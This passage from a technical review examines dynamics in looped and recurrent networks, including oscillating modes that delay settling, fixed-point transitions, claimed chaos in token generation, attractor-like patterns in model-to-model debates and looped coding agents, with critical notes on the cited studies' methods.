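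They calculated the Jacobian at each such point and selected cases where the slowest mode oscillated. FPRM's mode turned by a median of 179.7 degrees per step, flipping almost exactly from one side to the other each time. The median for HRM was only 3.9 degrees.

A slow mode can delay everything it pushes on. Take

u(t+1) = −0.95u(t)
e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + u(t)

where u is the oscillating mode and e is the rest of the state. If both start at 1, e takes 83 steps to fall below 0.01 for good. With u removed, it takes seven.

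Park and Rusch made the equivalent change in the real networks. Once the state was close to the solution, they halved or removed its oscillating part, left everything else unchanged and let the network continue. The Jacobian accurately predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how much sooner it would settle. Removing the oscillating part reduced the settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

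These results are good evidence that the oscillating mode delays settling near a solution. The delay comes from the mode's slow decay, so a non-oscillating mode that decayed equally slowly would have a similar effect. The results also come from cases selected because an oscillating mode was the slowest one, so they do not show how often oscillating modes cause the delay.

They tested whether oscillation is useful earlier by halving FPRM's movement along its alternating direction at every step from a chosen time on. As a control, they removed the same amount of movement along a direction that did not oscillate.

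| Change to FPRM | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation suppressed before the answer stabilised | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Equal movement removed in another direction | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Oscillation suppressed after the answer stabilised | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

The same kind of motion may therefore help the network find the answer but delay settling once the answer is fixed. The evidence that it helps early on is weaker, because the interval for early suppression almost reaches zero and overlaps the control's. The early and late directions also may not be the same mode, because the researchers estimated the early one from the network's recent movements but found the late one from the Jacobian at the solution.

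QRR is a network designed so that one kind of rotation cannot affect its answer. Each token's state has a phase that doesn't change the prediction, so the network stops once only the phase is still changing. QRR solved 97.9% of difficult Sudoku puzzles, compared with 91.5% for the published FPRM model, and stopped after a median of 27 steps instead of 122. QRR also has a new feature that carries momentum from step to step, and its accuracy fell to 87.8% without that feature.

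The dispute is still unresolved for language models. One could test it by repeating the early and late suppression in Huginn at tokens whose states orbit, then checking whether this harms predictions more than removing equally large movements elsewhere.

### Different dynamics at equal accuracy

A looped network's initial weights may partly determine whether its state orbits. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained 15 tiny looped networks, each with a state of 16 numbers, to report whether a signal was positive or negative. In some trials the signal disappeared partway through, so the network had to remember its decision. All 15 were 100% accurate on new trials.

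Kim then applied an increasingly strong signal against a stored decision and followed that decision's fixed point. The networks behaved in several ways:

- In a "fold", the stable point met a saddle and both disappeared, so the state moved to the other decision.
- In a "Neimark–Sacker" transition, a complex pair of eigenvalues reached magnitude 1. The fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state kept moving near it.
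- In a "rigid" network, both decisions stayed stable over the whole range tested.

Of ten networks with identical settings but different initial weights, five had folds, one had a Neimark–Sacker transition, one was rigid and three had only one stable state. This qualifies the earlier finding that networks trained on the same task share their fixed-point structure.

The type of transition also determines how long a decision takes. After a fold, the state must pass the "ghost" of the vanished fixed point, as the one-unit memory did in the section on fixed points. If the signal exceeds the critical strength by ε, the passage time is proportional to 1/√ε, so the decision takes ten times as many passes when the signal is 100 times closer to the critical strength. Measurements from seven networks closely matched this.

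The network with the Neimark–Sacker transition did not follow it. Its state began to circle, completing a turn about every 42 passes, but it escaped to the other decision only when the signal was 29% stronger than when the circling began. This result comes from a single network.

The amount of rotation at rest did not predict which transition a network would have. Kim measured the skew-symmetric share of the resting Jacobian, which ranged from 0.067 to 0.140 in networks with folds and from 0.098 to 0.190 in Neimark–Sacker networks. A rotation score from one operating condition can therefore miss a difference that appears when the input changes. These networks were trained with a penalty on movement of the state, unlike Huginn, so the proportions of fold and Neimark–Sacker networks may not carry over to looped language models.

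### Recurrence through generated text

Ordinary language models also have a recurrence, because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next. The state of this process is the text so far and the stored activations that later tokens can attend to. Each token is one time step, whereas a looped model also has time steps within each token.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this recurrence in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They recorded the newest token's hidden state at each layer. They also used a separate text encoder to convert each output sentence into a vector, which represents the sentence's meaning but not the model's internal state.

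Researchers slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt, then had the model choose its most likely next token at each step. At first, the original and changed runs usually produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Eventually the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped. About 10% of the pairs of runs followed other patterns.

This sensitivity, which Jaca and colleagues interpret as a sign of chaos, can arise without chaos because choosing a token is an abrupt decision that can separate nearby states. For example, under the rule h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 1 for positive h and 0.5h(t) − 1 for negative h, states starting at 0.001 and −0.001 move to about 1 and −1, then settle at 2 and −2. The Lyapunov exponent is still negative on both paths because the slope is 0.5 everywhere except at the jump.

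The measurements resemble this example in that most of the growth in distance came from jumps, so exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. The researchers therefore also counted how many tokens the runs shared before they first differed. The count is a useful measure of how reproducible the output is, but it cannot establish chaos by itself.

Attention and the feedforward layers are a possible source of growth inside the network, because they amplified small changes, while normalisation limited them. When tracked across layers, a change grew in the early layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank near the output. The layer measurements gave similar results in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters. However, growth within one pass through the layers does not imply sustained growth over many tokens, just as transient growth does not make a recurrent network unstable.

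Jaca and colleagues also made recurrence plots, which mark every pair of times when the state was at nearly the same place. They report that the plots resemble those of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and that the hidden states have a fractal structure, especially in the last layers. Neither result is decisive. They set the threshold for closeness so that each plot had the same share of marked pairs, which makes plots comparable but guarantees that even random noise has recurrences. A long random walk through a high-dimensional space also has a fractal dimension of only 2. Comparing the results with surrogate trajectories of the same smoothness would be a better test.

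### Conversations that end in similar places

In a conversation between two models, each one's output becomes the other's input, which forms a closed loop. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for stable patterns in such loops across seven models and 20 controversial topics. In each 20-turn debate, one participant supported a claim and the other opposed it. The participants were either two copies of the same model or two different models.

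This study measured only the output text. The researchers used a text encoder to convert each response into a vector of 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. In debates between copies of the same model, all the models' responses began in a similar region and then separated into regions characteristic of each model. This also happened when the participants had neutral roles. Selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with different random seeds.

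Ko and Geiping call these regions "attractor-like basins". They support this with a score that divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the average squared distance of a model's own endpoints from their centre. They treat a score above 1 as evidence of separation. However, if V_A and V_B are the spreads of the two models' endpoints and D is the distance between their centres, the score is

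1 + (V_B + D²)/V_A

which is above 1 even when the two sets of endpoints are identical. Identical sets score 2. The reported scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and four of the eight were below 2. The regions could still be distinct, since sets of points can be easy to separate in 384 dimensions despite a large spread, but this score does not establish it. The repeated debates are better evidence that each model tends towards a particular style.

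Showing that a region is an attractor also requires showing that conversations return to it from elsewhere. A researcher could test this by inserting several turns in a different style and seeing whether the models drift back. The debates between different models come closer to such a test, because each partner pushes the other away from its usual path. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which took on some of its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

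Ko and Geiping also describe earlier examples. Wang and colleagues found that repeated paraphrasing settled into alternating between two versions, a periodic orbit in text. Anthropic reported in 2025 that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages.

A model can reach the same wording by different internal routes, so similar text does not imply similar hidden states. Work by Lu and colleagues (2026), cited by Ko and Geiping, comes closer to the internal dynamics by identifying an "Assistant Axis" in a model's activations. The model drifts along this axis during long conversations, particularly those that involve vulnerable users or reflection on the conversation itself. Recording the models' positions along the axis during debates would show whether the regions in the text have internal counterparts.

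### Agents that use tools

A language agent that runs programs or edits files has a further loop, because its actions change the files and messages it reads next. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) tests looping on such work by comparing versions of a coding model with one to four loops on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software projects. The score rose from 43.0% without looping to 64.4% with two loops, then fell to 27.6% with three.

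The paper chooses the number of loops by weighing the improvement from another pass against the drawbacks its design introduces between loops. The drop in scores at three loops therefore may not mean that a settled state became unstable. The scores are for finished tasks, so a low score could come from poor predictions on each pass, drift over many actions, or both.

The internal measurements come from single prompts, puzzles and conversations, so they do not show how an agent's activations move during a long task with tools. Researchers could record the hidden state at the same point in every turn, then replay the same tool outputs to copies of the agent with slightly altered activations. If the copies converged under replay but diverged when their own actions determined the tool outputs, the divergence would depend on feedback through the tools. The replay would also have to fix the agent's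 earlier messages, because these carry information from one turn to the next.
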